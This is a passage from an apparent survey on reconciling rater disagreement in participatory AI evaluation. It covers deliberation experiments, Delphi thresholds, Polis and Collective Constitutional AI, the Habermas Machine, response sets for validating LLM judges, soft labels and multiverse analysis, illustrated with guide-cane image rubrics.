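Joaquin Navajas and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (2018). They asked 5,180 people at a live event general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, agreed on an answer in groups of five, and then answered alone again. The average of the groups' answers was considerably more accurate than the average of the first private answers. Even the average of four groups' answers, from 20 people, was more accurate than the average of thousands of people who had not yet talked. Both sides of the comparison were averages, so pooling cannot explain the gain.

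Discussion can also help people label data more accurately. In a 2019 paper, Quanze Chen, Jonathan Bragg and colleagues describe their system Cicero, in which crowdworkers who disagree argue in a live text chat and can then change their answers. In one task, workers decided whether a sentence states a particular relationship, such as that a person lived in a place. Their average accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points under earlier systems that allowed less back-and-forth. On a word game with many possible answers, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%.

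These effects are large, but both studies measured accuracy against answers the researchers already treated as correct. Mushkani cites Cicero as evidence that discussion can improve difficult judgements without implying that a single right answer exists. Accuracy gains measured this way cannot support the second half of that claim. Nobody has a reference answer for whether a proper guide cane may have red tape.

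In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), Mike Schaekermann and colleagues studied something closer to contested criteria. They had crowdworkers discuss two text-labelling tasks, one fairly objective and the other, spotting sarcasm, more subjective. Discussion improved accuracy but did not settle every case. Whether workers could resolve a case depended on how much they disagreed at first and why, and on how much they discussed it and how well. Even the sarcasm task usually has a correct answer, however, because the writer either meant the remark sarcastically or did not.

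The experiments therefore support discussion most strongly when people disagree because someone lacks information or has misread a criterion. Many disputes in participatory evaluation, including those over ramps, are of this kind. When people have different goals, accuracy can't measure whether a discussion succeeded. An evaluator could instead test whether participants understand each other better, for example by asking those who accept the tape to state the objection to it, then asking the objectors whether that statement is correct.

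### Who persuades whom

Some political theorists doubt that discussion gives everyone's reasons a fair hearing. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), Lynn Sanders argued that some people are better than others at getting a group to listen, whatever the quality of their reasons. She pointed to research on American juries, where men and people of higher social status tended to talk more. She proposed testimony instead, in which people describe their experience in their own way and do not have to look for common ground. Iris Marion Young, in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), added that people can take part in a discussion and still lack influence because others dismiss the way they speak. She wanted storytelling and rhetoric to count alongside argument.

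Participants in the South Asian workshops often knew that a picture was wrong but struggled to explain why beyond saying "there's a vibe". This suggests a practical problem for evaluators, because a group that counts only well-stated reasons can overlook this kind of knowledge and accept a mistaken view that is better expressed. A facilitator can help by asking participants for a memory or for a second picture that looks right. In Montréal, hearing about others' experiences helped participants clear up some differences, so testimony can also be useful within a deliberative session.

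Anonymity offers less protection in a live discussion than in writing. Participants in the American chatbot study used two letters instead of their names, but they appeared on video, so the others could see and hear who was speaking. Their second ratings were anonymous, which protected their final answers but could not make anyone speak up during the discussion.

Unequal influence can be fair. Wheelchair users, for example, should have more say than others about whether a wheelchair can get down a street. An evaluator could look for domination by checking whose private ratings best predict the group's shared ratings on each criterion. Knowledge is a plausible explanation if wheelchair users have the most influence on accessibility and other people on other criteria, but status is more likely if the same confident person prevails on every criterion.

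Cass Sunstein described a different danger in *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002). He argued that after a discussion, members of a group tend to hold a more extreme version of the view they leaned towards at the start. When most members lean one way, the group hears mostly arguments for that side. People also adjust their positions so the others will think well of them.

Polarization can look like successful reconciliation. Suppose the members of one group rate a taped cane 4, 5, 5 and 6 out of 7, and all give it a 6 after talking. The members of a second group start at 2, 3, 3 and 4, and all end at 2. An evaluator who measures agreement only within groups will see that both reached full agreement, but miss that the gap between their averages doubled from 2 points to 4.

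Groups drawn from a single community, like those of Bergman and colleagues, may be more likely to polarize if their members start out with similar views. But Sunstein also saw a benefit in letting people with little power talk among themselves, since they may develop views they would keep quiet about in a mixed group. An evaluator could hold separate discussions first and then bring people from the different groups together.

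Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood and colleagues tested for these distortions in *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), using data from 21 Deliberative Polls. In these events, a sample of the public receives balanced briefing materials, talks in moderated small groups and questions experts. Participants answer the same questionnaire privately before and after. Across 2,601 group-issue pairs, the researchers checked whether members' attitudes became more alike, moved towards the nearer extreme, or moved towards the views of socially advantaged members. They found that none of these changes was strong or routine. Attitudes became very slightly more alike, but on average they moved slightly away from the extremes and the views of the advantaged.

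This is good evidence that domination and polarization are not inevitable. It applies best to sessions with similar safeguards, and unlike the Montréal sessions, Deliberative Polls do not ask groups to agree on an answer. Discussion in particular groups could still be distorted even without a routine pattern, which matters to an evaluator who runs only two or three groups. The questionnaires were also fixed in advance, so the test could not detect whether advantaged people steered which topics a group discussed. That may be the most important kind of influence in a workshop that writes its own criteria.

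### Telling learning from deference

Suppose two of four participants object to the taped cane, and after a discussion all four accept it. The final ratings would be the same whether the two objectors learned something, such as what the tape means to deafblind people, or deferred to the others because of who they were or how many of them there were.

Deference is sometimes sensible. A person who can't read braille should take a braille reader's word on whether the dots in a picture mean anything. But if a cane user who thinks that a picture misrepresents people like her gives in because she is outnumbered, the evaluator has lost a real objection and gained a misleading consensus. Several kinds of data would help to tell learning from this kind of deference:

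| Evidence | What learning would look like | What deference would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Private ratings straight after the discussion | Close to the group's view | Often closer to the person's first rating |
| Private ratings some weeks later | Mostly unchanged | More likely to drift back |
| Ratings of new pictures | Consistent with the reason the person accepted | Often consistent with the person's earlier view |
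| Explanations for the change | A fact or argument | The size of the majority or trust in a speaker |

None of these signs is conclusive. People forget good arguments, and they can invent a respectable reason for having given in. Someone can also sincerely defer to the group and apply its rule to new pictures without knowing why the group adopted it.

An evaluator could get a clearer answer from an experiment that randomly assigns participants to see other people's reasons without their ratings, their ratings without their reasons, both, or neither. Everyone would then rate the same pictures again. Those who saw neither would show how much ratings change anyway on a second attempt. If people who saw only ratings changed their own as much as people who saw both, the reasons probably added little. The evaluator would need to edit the reasons before showing them, because a sentence such as "most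 of us think the tape is fine" reveals how most people rated the picture.

In Montréal, participants gave private ratings before the discussion and a shared rating after it. Without a second set of private ratings, we can't tell whether the people who accepted a shared rating agreed with it. Bergman and colleagues collected private ratings both before and after discussion. Comparing the two sets would show which chatbot conversations people rated differently after discussion, and whether their ratings rose or fell. However, without a comparison group that rated twice with no discussion, some of these changes could be ordinary inconsistency.

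## Reconciling disagreement through written rounds and drafted statements

People can also work through a disagreement in writing, without meeting. Nobody has to argue against a confident speaker, and hundreds of people can take part. But they still influence each other, because the organizers usually show them what the rest of the group thinks.

### The Delphi method

In a Delphi process, a panel rates proposals anonymously over several rounds and sees a summary of everyone's ratings in between. An evaluator who wanted to settle the criteria for a guide cane could run one in five steps:

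1. She asks an open question, such as "What must a picture of a guide cane show?", and turns the answers into a list of possible criteria. *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure*, a review of medical studies, found that most skipped this step, which leaves the researchers' own ideas in charge.
2. Participants rate each criterion privately, often from 1 (not essential) to 9 (absolutely essential), and can add reasons.
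3. She sends each person a summary of the group's ratings, usually with that person's own earlier rating beside it.
4. Everyone rates the criteria again and can keep or change their answers.
5. She stops asking about a criterion once agreement reaches a threshold that she set beforehand. The whole process ends after a fixed number of rounds, or when ratings hardly move from one round to the next.

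The summary in step 3 can be an average, a chart of all the ratings or a set of comments. According to *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors*, some researchers pass on every comment, while others pass on only those from people who gave unusually high or low ratings. The second approach makes an outnumbered objector's reasons more likely to be noticed.

### How the threshold decides which criteria survive

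Researchers set very different thresholds for agreement. *Which aspects facilitate the adherence of patients with low back pain* required 60%, while *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* required 85%. *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)* (2026) used 80% and describes 75% as the common choice.

Some rules also limit how many people may reject an item. Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016), in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, asked patients and health professionals what surgical trials should measure and what surgeons should tell patients. In the last round, they kept an item if at least 70% of either group rated it 7 to 9 and fewer than 15% of that group rated it 1 to 3.

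Suppose 20 cane users rate three criteria:

| Criterion | Rated 7–9 | Rated 1–3 | 60% rule | 75% rule | 80% rule | 70% rule with a limit on low ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White sections | 95% | 0% | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| No red tape | 75% | 20% | Keep | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| Visible handle | 70% | 0% | Keep | Drop | Drop | Keep |

The 75% rule keeps the criterion banning tape and drops the one about the handle, while the rule from the surgical studies keeps the handle criterion and drops the ban. A limit on low ratings, like any high threshold, lets a minority block a criterion but not add one.

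A small panel can make a consensus threshold stricter than its stated percentage. In *Consensus Statements Among European Sleep Surgery Experts on Tongue, Hypopharynx, and Supraglottis*, meeting the 80% threshold required ten of the 12 panellists, or 83%.

A consensus threshold can also be based on how closely people's answers match, rather than on whether they support a proposal. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts answered some questions on five-point scales, such as how vulnerable something is to AI risks. Consensus required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it. If 55% of experts had answered "extremely vulnerable" and 45% "highly vulnerable", this would not have counted as consensus, even though all of them would have rated the vulnerability as high or extreme.

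### Delphi panels on AI evaluation

Most of the Delphi work on AI evaluation described here relied on experts. For *A Position Statement on Endovascular Models and Effectiveness Metrics for Mechanical Thrombectomy* (2026), a panel considered how to test AI-assisted robots that remove blood clots. The organisers closed each question that reached 80% agreement and asked the others again, telling panellists the current percentage of agreement. For *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025), a panel that began with 60 clinical and technical experts considered the pitfalls of testing surgical AI over six rounds. A Delphi process is participatory only if the people affected are on the panel, as patients were in the studies by Brookes and colleagues.

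A larger project covers AI evaluation in general. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for reporting evaluation results in a common format, mentions a Delphi process on evaluation standards that was still under way. One author is affiliated with Evals-Consensus, an initiative to agree on good evaluation practice, so the process is probably part of that initiative. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (AI Evaluation Digest, 2026) described the project as preregistered, with participants from policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice.

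AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that Evals-Consensus has published its first guidance, after a public consultation and a Delphi process. The guidance recommends shared practices for constructing, documenting, maintaining and using evaluations, and for reporting their results. Individuals and organisations around the world signed a statement supporting it. The newsletter does not report votes on individual recommendations, and a signature shows support for the guidance as a whole, so readers cannot tell which parts the panel found hard to agree on.

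### What feedback does to people's ratings

Brookes and colleagues ran a randomised experiment inside each of three Delphi processes. After the first round, some participants saw a summary of ratings only from their own group (patients or professionals). The others saw separate summaries for both groups.

Patients and professionals who saw both groups' summaries agreed on whether to keep 74–94% of the items, depending on the study, compared with 65–82% among those who saw only their own group's. People who saw both summaries did not change more of their ratings than the others, or change them by larger amounts. The spread of ratings narrowed after either kind of feedback, and narrowed more when people saw both groups' ratings.

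The feedback consisted of numbers without reasons, so participants were not responding to each other's arguments. The change could still reflect more than conformity, because a surgeon who sees that patients rate an outcome highly learns something about patients. But an objector to the tape ban who sees only that 75% of the panel supports it learns that she is outnumbered, but not why the others support the ban.

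The kind of feedback also affected which items were kept. Between 3% and 22% of items were kept with one kind of feedback but not the other. Some of this difference is probably chance, because certain groups had fewer than 40 people. Even before anyone saw feedback, the share of people rating an item 7 to 9 differed between groups by ten percentage points or more on 9–29% of items. Nobody rated the items twice without feedback, so it is unknown how much ratings would have converged anyway.

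Organisers can add to the pressure to agree. In the last round of the sleep surgery study, they suggested that panellists check whether they were in the minority and asked dissenters for their reasons. They acknowledge that this may have increased consensus. Asking only dissenters for reasons makes it easier to give in than to hold out. An evaluator could ask both sides for reasons, or ask supporters to answer the main objection.

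### Agreement can rise because people leave

Suppose 14 of 20 participants, or 70%, support a ban on tape. If three of the six objectors skip the next round and nobody changes their mind, support rises to 14 of 17, or 82%, and the ban passes an 80% threshold.

Losing three people out of 20 is normal. *Individuals vs. BARD*, a study of software for group reasoning, gives about 15%, 30% and 50% as typical losses at the second round. In the surgical AI project, between 46% and 70% of the panel took part in each round.

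It is less clear whether dissenters are especially likely to leave. The review of medical studies and *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?* (Nasa, Schultz and Battaglini, 2026) both warn that they may be, but neither measures it. People also leave for ordinary reasons, such as holidays, long questionnaires and loss of interest, according to *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing which outcomes to measure in medical trials.

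In a useful check, *Strengthening the Reporting Of Pharmacogenetic Studies* calculated each person's average first-round rating and compared the people who left with those who stayed. An evaluator should also compare the two groups' ratings of any contested criterion. Someone who rates nearly everything highly but leaves because of the tape ban could have a typical average rating.

Researchers can also report disagreement in a Delphi process instead of treating it as a failure. The study on intellectual disability listed items that never reached its consensus threshold as areas of divergence. Nasa and colleagues argue that this should be standard practice, since persistent disagreement often shows where experts are uncertain.

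### Voting on statements that participants write

Polis is an online platform where participants both write statements and vote on them. Each statement must be under 140 characters. Other participants can vote agree, disagree or pass, but can't reply directly. The software places people who voted alike near each other on a map and divides them into groups based on their votes, not on age, disability or any other personal characteristic.

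Christopher Small and colleagues explain in *Polis: Scaling Deliberation by Mapping High Dimensional Opinion Spaces* (2021) how the platform finds statements that appeal across groups. For each group, it calculates:

agreement rate = (members who agree + 1) ÷ (members who voted + 2)

The vote count includes passes. Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator prevents a handful of votes from producing a rate of 0 or 1. The statement's group-informed consensus score is the product of the groups' rates.

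Suppose the software finds one group of 80 people and another of 20, and everyone votes on two statements:

| | Statement A | Statement B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in the group of 80 | 95% | 70% |
| Agreement in the group of 20 | 10% | 70% |
| Overall agreement | 78% | 70% |
| Product of the two percentages | 0.095 | 0.49 |
| Score with the extra 1 and 2 | 0.128 | 0.474 |

Statement A has more supporters, but statement B scores far higher because both groups support it. The score multiplies the groups' support rates, so low support in either group is enough to give a statement a low score. Scores are comparable only within one conversation because the product also depends on the number of groups. With 70% support in every group, it is 0.49 for two groups but 0.24 for four.

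The protection also depends on whether the software puts a minority in its own group. Suppose five deafblind participants vote like other cane users on everything except tape. The software would probably put them in a larger group. If that group has 50 members and the other 45 all support a ban on tape, the group's agreement is still 90%, and the ban can score well despite the five participants' objections.

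### The FAccT conference consults its community

In *Taking Stock at FAccT*, Dudy, Simson and Long (2026) report on a Polis exercise they organised to ask researchers about their own conference. FAccT is an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. At its 2025 meeting, three pairs of participants wrote 33 opening statements by completing phrases such as "FAccT should…". The wider community could then vote and add statements online for about five weeks.

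By the end, 128 people had cast 4,531 votes on 61 statements, two of which the researchers later discarded as incomplete or unintelligible. On the other 59, 49.1% of votes were to agree, 16.6% to disagree and 34.3% to pass. Dudy and colleagues analyse these votes by theme and give percentages for all participants together. Without separate figures for opinion groups, readers cannot calculate group-informed consensus or tell whether the same people were on the losing side each time.

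Participants agreed more on broad values than on how to put them into practice. They had a strong consensus that FAccT should be open and welcoming, but not on free registration for PhD students. Votes on Polis showed mixed opinions about corporate funding, even though a speaker who raised concerns about it at the conference's town hall meeting had received a standing ovation.

Passing made some results hard to interpret, much as neutral answers did in the Montréal image study. For example, 68% agreed that the conference should offer more opportunities to meet people, 4% disagreed and 27% passed. The paper's summary calls this strong agreement, although the paper requires more than 75% for strong consensus. Excluding passes, 94% agreed.

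Early statements also received more votes, because only nine of the 128 participants returned after their first session. A proposal for local meetups for people who can't get a visa had some of the highest agreement among the practical proposals. But it was added after at least 53 people had joined, and most of them probably never saw it.

The format gave people little room to work through a disagreement. They could respond to a statement only by writing a new one, and readers couldn't always tell which statement it answered. One participant wrote that Polis was "not a useful way to have a conversation about these issues". Anonymity made it safer to express unpopular views, but it also prevented the researchers from checking who had taken part or ruling out repeat voting from different devices. Participants did not help revise the final report or have any formal say in what the conference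 did with it.

Dudy and colleagues therefore recommend Polis for the early stages of a project, when breadth matters more than depth. For a rubric, an evaluator could use it to quickly find which of 50 proposed criteria people disagree about, then take those to a discussion.

### From public statements to a chatbot's rules

AI developers have used the same platform to write rules for a model. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans how an AI chatbot should behave. Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues describe the project in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and the software found two opinion groups among them.

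The researchers selected statements that both groups supported, combined similar ones and reworded them as instructions for a language model. They left out statements that divided the groups, including one that would have put individual liberty above collective welfare. They identified these divisions from voting patterns rather than their own impressions.

In 2025, OpenAI started from chatbot answers instead of general statements. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers, then compared their choices with its Model Spec, the document describing how its models should behave. Where participants disagreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI changed some passages and declined to change others. The rankings showed what people preferred in particular cases, but OpenAI still had to decide which general rule explained those preferences and whether to adopt it.

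### Letting a language model draft the compromise

In Polis, a compromise appears only if somebody thinks of it and writes it down. The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, writes possible compromises itself. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested it in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), using questions about British politics and society. It works in five steps:

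1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's shared view.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines these predictions to select the most promising ones.
4. Members judge the selected drafts and write critiques of the leading one.
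5. The system uses the critiques to draft new versions, and the members choose among them.

The experiments involved 5,734 participants. When groups compared the system's statements with statements by human mediators, they preferred the system's 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants, not professional facilitators. Participants also found the system's statements clearer, more informative and less biased, and their views often moved closer together. The researchers found similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population.

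Tessler and colleagues also checked whether the system ignored minority views. They converted opinions, critiques and group statements into lists of numbers that represent their content, then compared them. Successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority position. However, a statement can mention an objection without giving the objector anything she asked for. For example, "Some people worry that tape is misleading, but it should be allowed" mentions both sides but gives only one what it wants. An evaluator would have to look at the minority's ratings separately to find out whether that group accepts a statement.

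The draft can also contain ideas that nobody in the group expressed. GPT-4o's own rubric for the braille notetaker required a screen, which the blind participants' rubric ruled out. A language model that drafts a shared criterion could introduce a similar assumption, and participants may miss it if the text is otherwise fluent and fair. An evaluator could ask the group to trace each requirement in the draft to something a participant wrote.

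### Wording that everyone accepts but nobody can score with

Delphi rounds, Polis votes and the Habermas Machine all favour wording that few people reject, and vague wording is harder to reject. Everyone might accept that "pictures should show guide canes accurately and respectfully". But someone scoring a picture of a taped cane still has to decide whether the tape is accurate and respectful, so the original dispute returns.

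In one exchange at FAccT, a participant proposed that the conference should not repeatedly take place in countries that require visas. Another replied that organisers should take visas into consideration, but that "should not" would be unfair to some locations. With the first wording, someone could check a list of venues and object. The second is easier to accept, but organisers could satisfy it by briefly discussing visas and then choosing the same country again.

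The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that a meeting of government institutes that test AI also produced general principles for evaluation but no consensus on how flexible report templates should be. Drafting a template requires people to specify exactly what an evaluator must report, so it can reveal disagreements that general principles leave hidden.

People can also agree on specific proposals. At FAccT, 71% supported local meetups and nobody opposed them, while 68% supported varying prices by country income and 14% opposed it. Both proposals are specific enough for someone to check whether the organisers carried them out. The clot-removal panel similarly rated particular effectiveness metrics, so any metric it endorsed was nearly ready for a tester to use. An evaluator can reduce the risk of vague agreement by putting specific criteria to a vote from the start.

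*Collective Constitutional AI* is the clearest evidence here that statements from the public can become working instructions. Huang and colleagues trained one model with the public's rules and another with Anthropic's own. The first showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed about as well on language and mathematics tests. But during training, the judge model only had to choose the better of two answers. "Choose the less biased answer" can work for that even if nobody has said how much bias is acceptable, whereas a pass-or-fail rubric needs a threshold. The comparison also tested whole sets of rules, so it can't show whether any particular rule worked as its supporters intended.

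A criterion can be clear but impossible to check. Reuel and colleagues built a reporting framework from 730 recommendations in 52 papers on AI evaluation, but they turned only part of it into fields on their public platform. The parts they left out include pilot runs and commitments made before testing, which often leave no trace in published documents. The same problem could affect a cane rubric that requires pictures to "follow consultation with blind people", because a judge cannot tell from a picture whether anyone was consulted.

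Neither the Habermas Machine study nor *Collective Constitutional AI* tested whether people from opposing sides would score the same outputs alike using the wording they had accepted. An evaluator could test this with about 20 pictures, half of them showing taped canes. After the group accepts a criterion, people from each side would apply it individually. If those who originally objected to tape fail the taped canes and the others pass them, the two sides interpret the accepted wording differently. The evaluator could then show the group those pictures and ask for more specific wording, much as MultEval lets a team see how a new wording changes the judge's verdicts. If the more specific version loses support, she has found the disagreement hidden by the vague one.

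## Measuring against more than one accepted answer

When raters still disagree after a discussion or vote, an evaluator can still score a system by keeping more than one accepted answer for each disputed output. She then compares the system, or the LLM judge that scores it, with all of them. The right method depends on whether individual raters find several answers reasonable or are each sure of one answer but disagree with each other.

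### Letting raters accept several answers

Most rating tasks make people pick one label even when two seem reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It arises when an item lacks context or the instructions define a property such as toxicity too loosely. They suggest collecting response sets instead, where each rater marks every answer they find reasonable.

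Suppose ten people rate an online comment. Four think only "toxic" is reasonable, two think only "not toxic" is, and four accept both. If those last four choose "not toxic" when forced to pick, 40% of the raters call the comment toxic. If raters can instead give a response set, which includes every answer they find reasonable, 80% accept "toxic". A website that removes comments once half the raters call them toxic would keep this one if it used the 40% figure and remove it if it used the 80% figure.

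Guerdan and colleagues describe how people's interpretations turn into single labels with a short formula:

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ is the share of raters whose considered view is each response set: 40% only "toxic", 20% only "not toxic" and 40% both. E stands for rater error, such as a misplaced click. F is what raters do when they have to choose one answer, and O is the resulting share of each label. With the same θ and no errors, different habits in F produce very different results:

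| What the four undecided raters do when forced | Share choosing "toxic" | Share accepting "toxic" in response sets |
|---|---|---|
| All choose "not toxic" | 40% | 80% |
| Two choose each label | 60% | 80% |
| All choose "toxic" | 80% | 80% |

Response sets remove the effect of F but not of E. If one of the four people who meant only "toxic" marks "not toxic" by mistake, the share accepting "toxic" drops to 70%.

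An evaluator can't recover response sets from single labels alone, because many different response sets can produce the same labels. Six firm votes for "not toxic" look the same as two firm votes and four reluctant ones. Guerdan and colleagues prove that recovery is possible only if the options cover every combination of answers. An evaluator can do this by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to choose it whenever both labels are reasonable.

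Response sets also help distinguish a vague criterion from a contested one. Suppose ten cane users judge a picture of a taped cane, and five pass it while five fail it. If all ten would have accepted either verdict, the criterion probably needs clearer wording. If each would have accepted only the verdict they gave, the disagreement is real, and the response sets will show the same even split. Chen and Zhang's ranges help make a similar distinction for ratings on a continuous scale.

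### How forced choices can favour the wrong judge

Evaluators usually choose an LLM judge by checking how often its labels match people's. This can mislead them if the judge and the people handle undecided cases differently. For the comment above, a judge might find each label reasonable as often as the ten raters do, but always choose "toxic" when both fit. It would call the comment toxic 80% of the time, compared with the raters' 40%, and look like a poor match. Another judge might never accept both labels, and find only "toxic" reasonable on 40% of its runs. It would match the forced labels perfectly but accept "toxic" half as often as the people do.

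Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters on 11 rating tasks, including relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. In the final version of their paper, which covers nine commercial language models, judges selected by standard validation performed 31% worse in the worst case than those selected with response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first for toxicity against forced labels, but its decisions on what to filter out were 30% less consistent with people's than those of Mistral Small, which ranked seventh against the same labels.

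The human response sets in these experiments were simulated because the existing datasets contained only single labels. The researchers had to assume how often a rater who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, and they tried a range of values based on how the language models behaved. For judging whether a summary is fluent, the estimates for three models ran from 0.1 to 0.53. In the example of ten raters, the value is four out of six, or 0.67, higher than any of those. The experiments therefore show that using forced labels can lead to choosing a bad judge, but not how often this happens with real people.

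They also suggest collecting both kinds of rating for a small sample instead of collecting all the ratings again. With only 100 such items, they could estimate F and choose judges almost as well as if they had known F exactly. When only single labels were available, comparing the full distribution of labels usually worked better than comparing majority labels. One distance measure for distributions did nearly as well as response sets until about 20–30% of the raters who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one.

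### Soft labels and distance scores

When raters are sure of their answers but disagree, the evaluator can keep the split as a soft label, which records the share of raters who chose each answer. Suppose 60% of raters accept a picture and 40% reject it. One judge predicts that everyone will accept it, and another predicts a split of 55 to 45. Both match the majority, so they get the same score when tested against the majority label.

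The Manhattan distance adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares. For the first judge it is |1 − 0.6| + |0 − 0.4|, or 0.8. For the second it is 0.05 + 0.05, or 0.1. A perfect prediction scores 0 and the worst possible score is 2. The two kinds of test can rank judges in opposite orders. A third judge that predicts a 45 to 55 split gets the majority wrong, but its distance of 0.3 is better than the first judge's 0.8.

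The Manhattan distance ignores how far apart two ratings are on a scale. If every rater gives a picture 4 out of 6, a judge that predicts all 5s scores the same as one that predicts all 1s. The Wasserstein distance, which *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) defines as the minimum movement needed to turn one distribution into another, puts the first judge 1 point away and the second 3 points away.

A competition called Learning With Disagreements tests systems in this way. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe its third edition, for which 15 teams submitted predictions. The teams had to predict the split of labels on each item and, in a separate task, the label that each individual rater gave. The organisers compared them with a baseline that always gave the most common answer in the training data:

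| What raters judged | Distance from the split: best system | Baseline | Error on individual raters: best system | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony in online replies | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Sarcasm, from 1 to 6 | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Whether two questions mean the same, from −5 to 5 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

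Lower numbers are better, but they are comparable only within a row. They are Manhattan distances for irony and logical inference, and Wasserstein distances for the two rating scales.

On irony, the best system was off by about 21 percentage points on average in predicting the share of raters who would find a reply ironic, compared with about 26 for the baseline. At predicting individual raters' judgments, the winner was right 71% of the time and the baseline 68%. No other team was significantly better than the baseline at predicting individual judgments.

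These modest results may partly reflect how few people rated each reply. A typical reply had about five raters, who give only a rough idea of what a larger group would say. If 60% of a population would call a reply ironic, even a system that predicted exactly 60% would be 0.33 away, on average, from the labels of five people picked at random. Some of the winner's 0.422 is therefore probably noise that no system could remove. An evaluator who uses distance scores should work out what a perfect prediction would score on her own panel before concluding that a judge is bad.

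The much better results in the last two rows come from an easier setting. In both datasets, the same four people labelled every item and explained their ratings in writing, and the leading systems used these explanations. An explanation such as "these ask different things" nearly reveals the rating. In all four datasets, the raters in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test whether a system could predict a new rater's views.

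### Scoring by perspective

A soft label does not record who disagrees. If every picture in a set gets a 60/40 split, the same 40% of raters may be rejecting all of them, or different raters may be rejecting each one. In the first case, the system consistently fails one group, so the evaluator needs separate scores for different points of view.

In one method, *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022), the evaluator specifies a jury, for example 12 cane users of whom four are deafblind. A model trained on individual raters' past labels predicts how each juror would vote on a new item, and the jury's combined vote becomes the verdict. When practitioners composed their own juries for judging toxic comments, 14% of the verdicts changed. An evaluator can also change the jury to see which verdicts depend on its membership. But the votes are predictions, made without the jurors evaluating the item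 themselves.

Jury learning also needs personal information about raters, such as their gender, race and politics, which many datasets lack. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, group raters by how they labelled the same items instead:

1. For each pair of raters, they calculate an agreement coefficient on the items that both labelled.
2. They treat low agreement as distance and use a standard algorithm to sort the raters into a fixed number of clusters.
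3. Within each cluster, a majority vote gives each item one label, so an item can have as many labels as there are clusters.
4. They train models to predict these labels.

Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech, Belay and colleagues found that models trained on clusters of raters did better than models trained on majority labels or on each rater separately. In a dataset of Nigerian Pidgin posts, for example, the 11 raters fell into clusters of three, three and five.

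However, like Muhumuza and colleagues, they measured success against the majority label for the whole panel, so the gains don't show that clustering represents minorities better. The gains may instead come from reducing noise. The algorithm also returns the requested number of clusters even if raters differ only at random. An evaluator can check for this by clustering raters on half of the items and seeing whether members of each cluster also agree on the rest.

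For a contested criterion, she often needs no algorithm, because the people involved can say which version they want. She can write one rubric for each version and score every output with all of them, which gives a pair of results such as the 25% and 40% for taped canes. She should then compare systems one rubric at a time. Suppose one generator scores 30% on the strict rubric and 52% on the lenient one, while another scores 24% and 47%. Their ranges largely overlap, but the first generator scores higher on both rubrics, so the dispute does not affect which is better.

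### Running every defensible version

A few disputed choices can produce many possible evaluations. Five contested criteria with two versions each produce 32 rubrics. If the evaluator is also unsure which of three cut-offs to use, there are 96 combinations. A multiverse analysis runs all of them and reports every result.

In *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a model that predicts whether someone in the United States has public health insurance. They varied four choices about building the model, such as whether it could use a person's race or sex, which produced 16,352 possible models. Four more choices about evaluation, including how to define fairness and which groups to compare, gave 48 ways to test each model, for 784,896 combinations in all.

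A full set of results makes it harder to hide a convenient choice. Researchers call it "fairness hacking" when someone tries many definitions or tests of fairness on the same model and reports only the one that makes it look best. With a multiverse, readers can see whether the reported result is typical or lies at the edge of the range. They can also change one choice while holding the others fixed, to see which disputes affect the result. If switching the rule on tape never changes which of two generators performs better, the two sides can agree on the better generator without settling their dispute about tape.

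Some combinations should be left out. Simson and colleagues cite an earlier review of 280 experiments on fair machine learning, which found that researchers took shortcuts such as removing members of ethnic minorities from the data. Simson and colleagues used a citizen science website to ask members of the public around the world which options were acceptable, and removed those that a wide majority rejected. The participants sometimes made better choices than professionals commonly do. But like any rule based on wide agreement, this step can remove an option that matters to a small group.

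The range of results and the choices that cause it are more informative than the percentage of combinations in which a generator passes, because that percentage depends on how the analyst wrote the list. If she includes nine slightly different rubrics that permit tape and one that forbids it, a generator that draws taped canes could pass 90% of the combinations, even if half the community wants tape forbidden.

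### When the system itself should reflect disagreement

So far the several accepted answers have belonged to the test. People may also want the AI system to show more than one view in its outputs. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three ways of doing this in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024):

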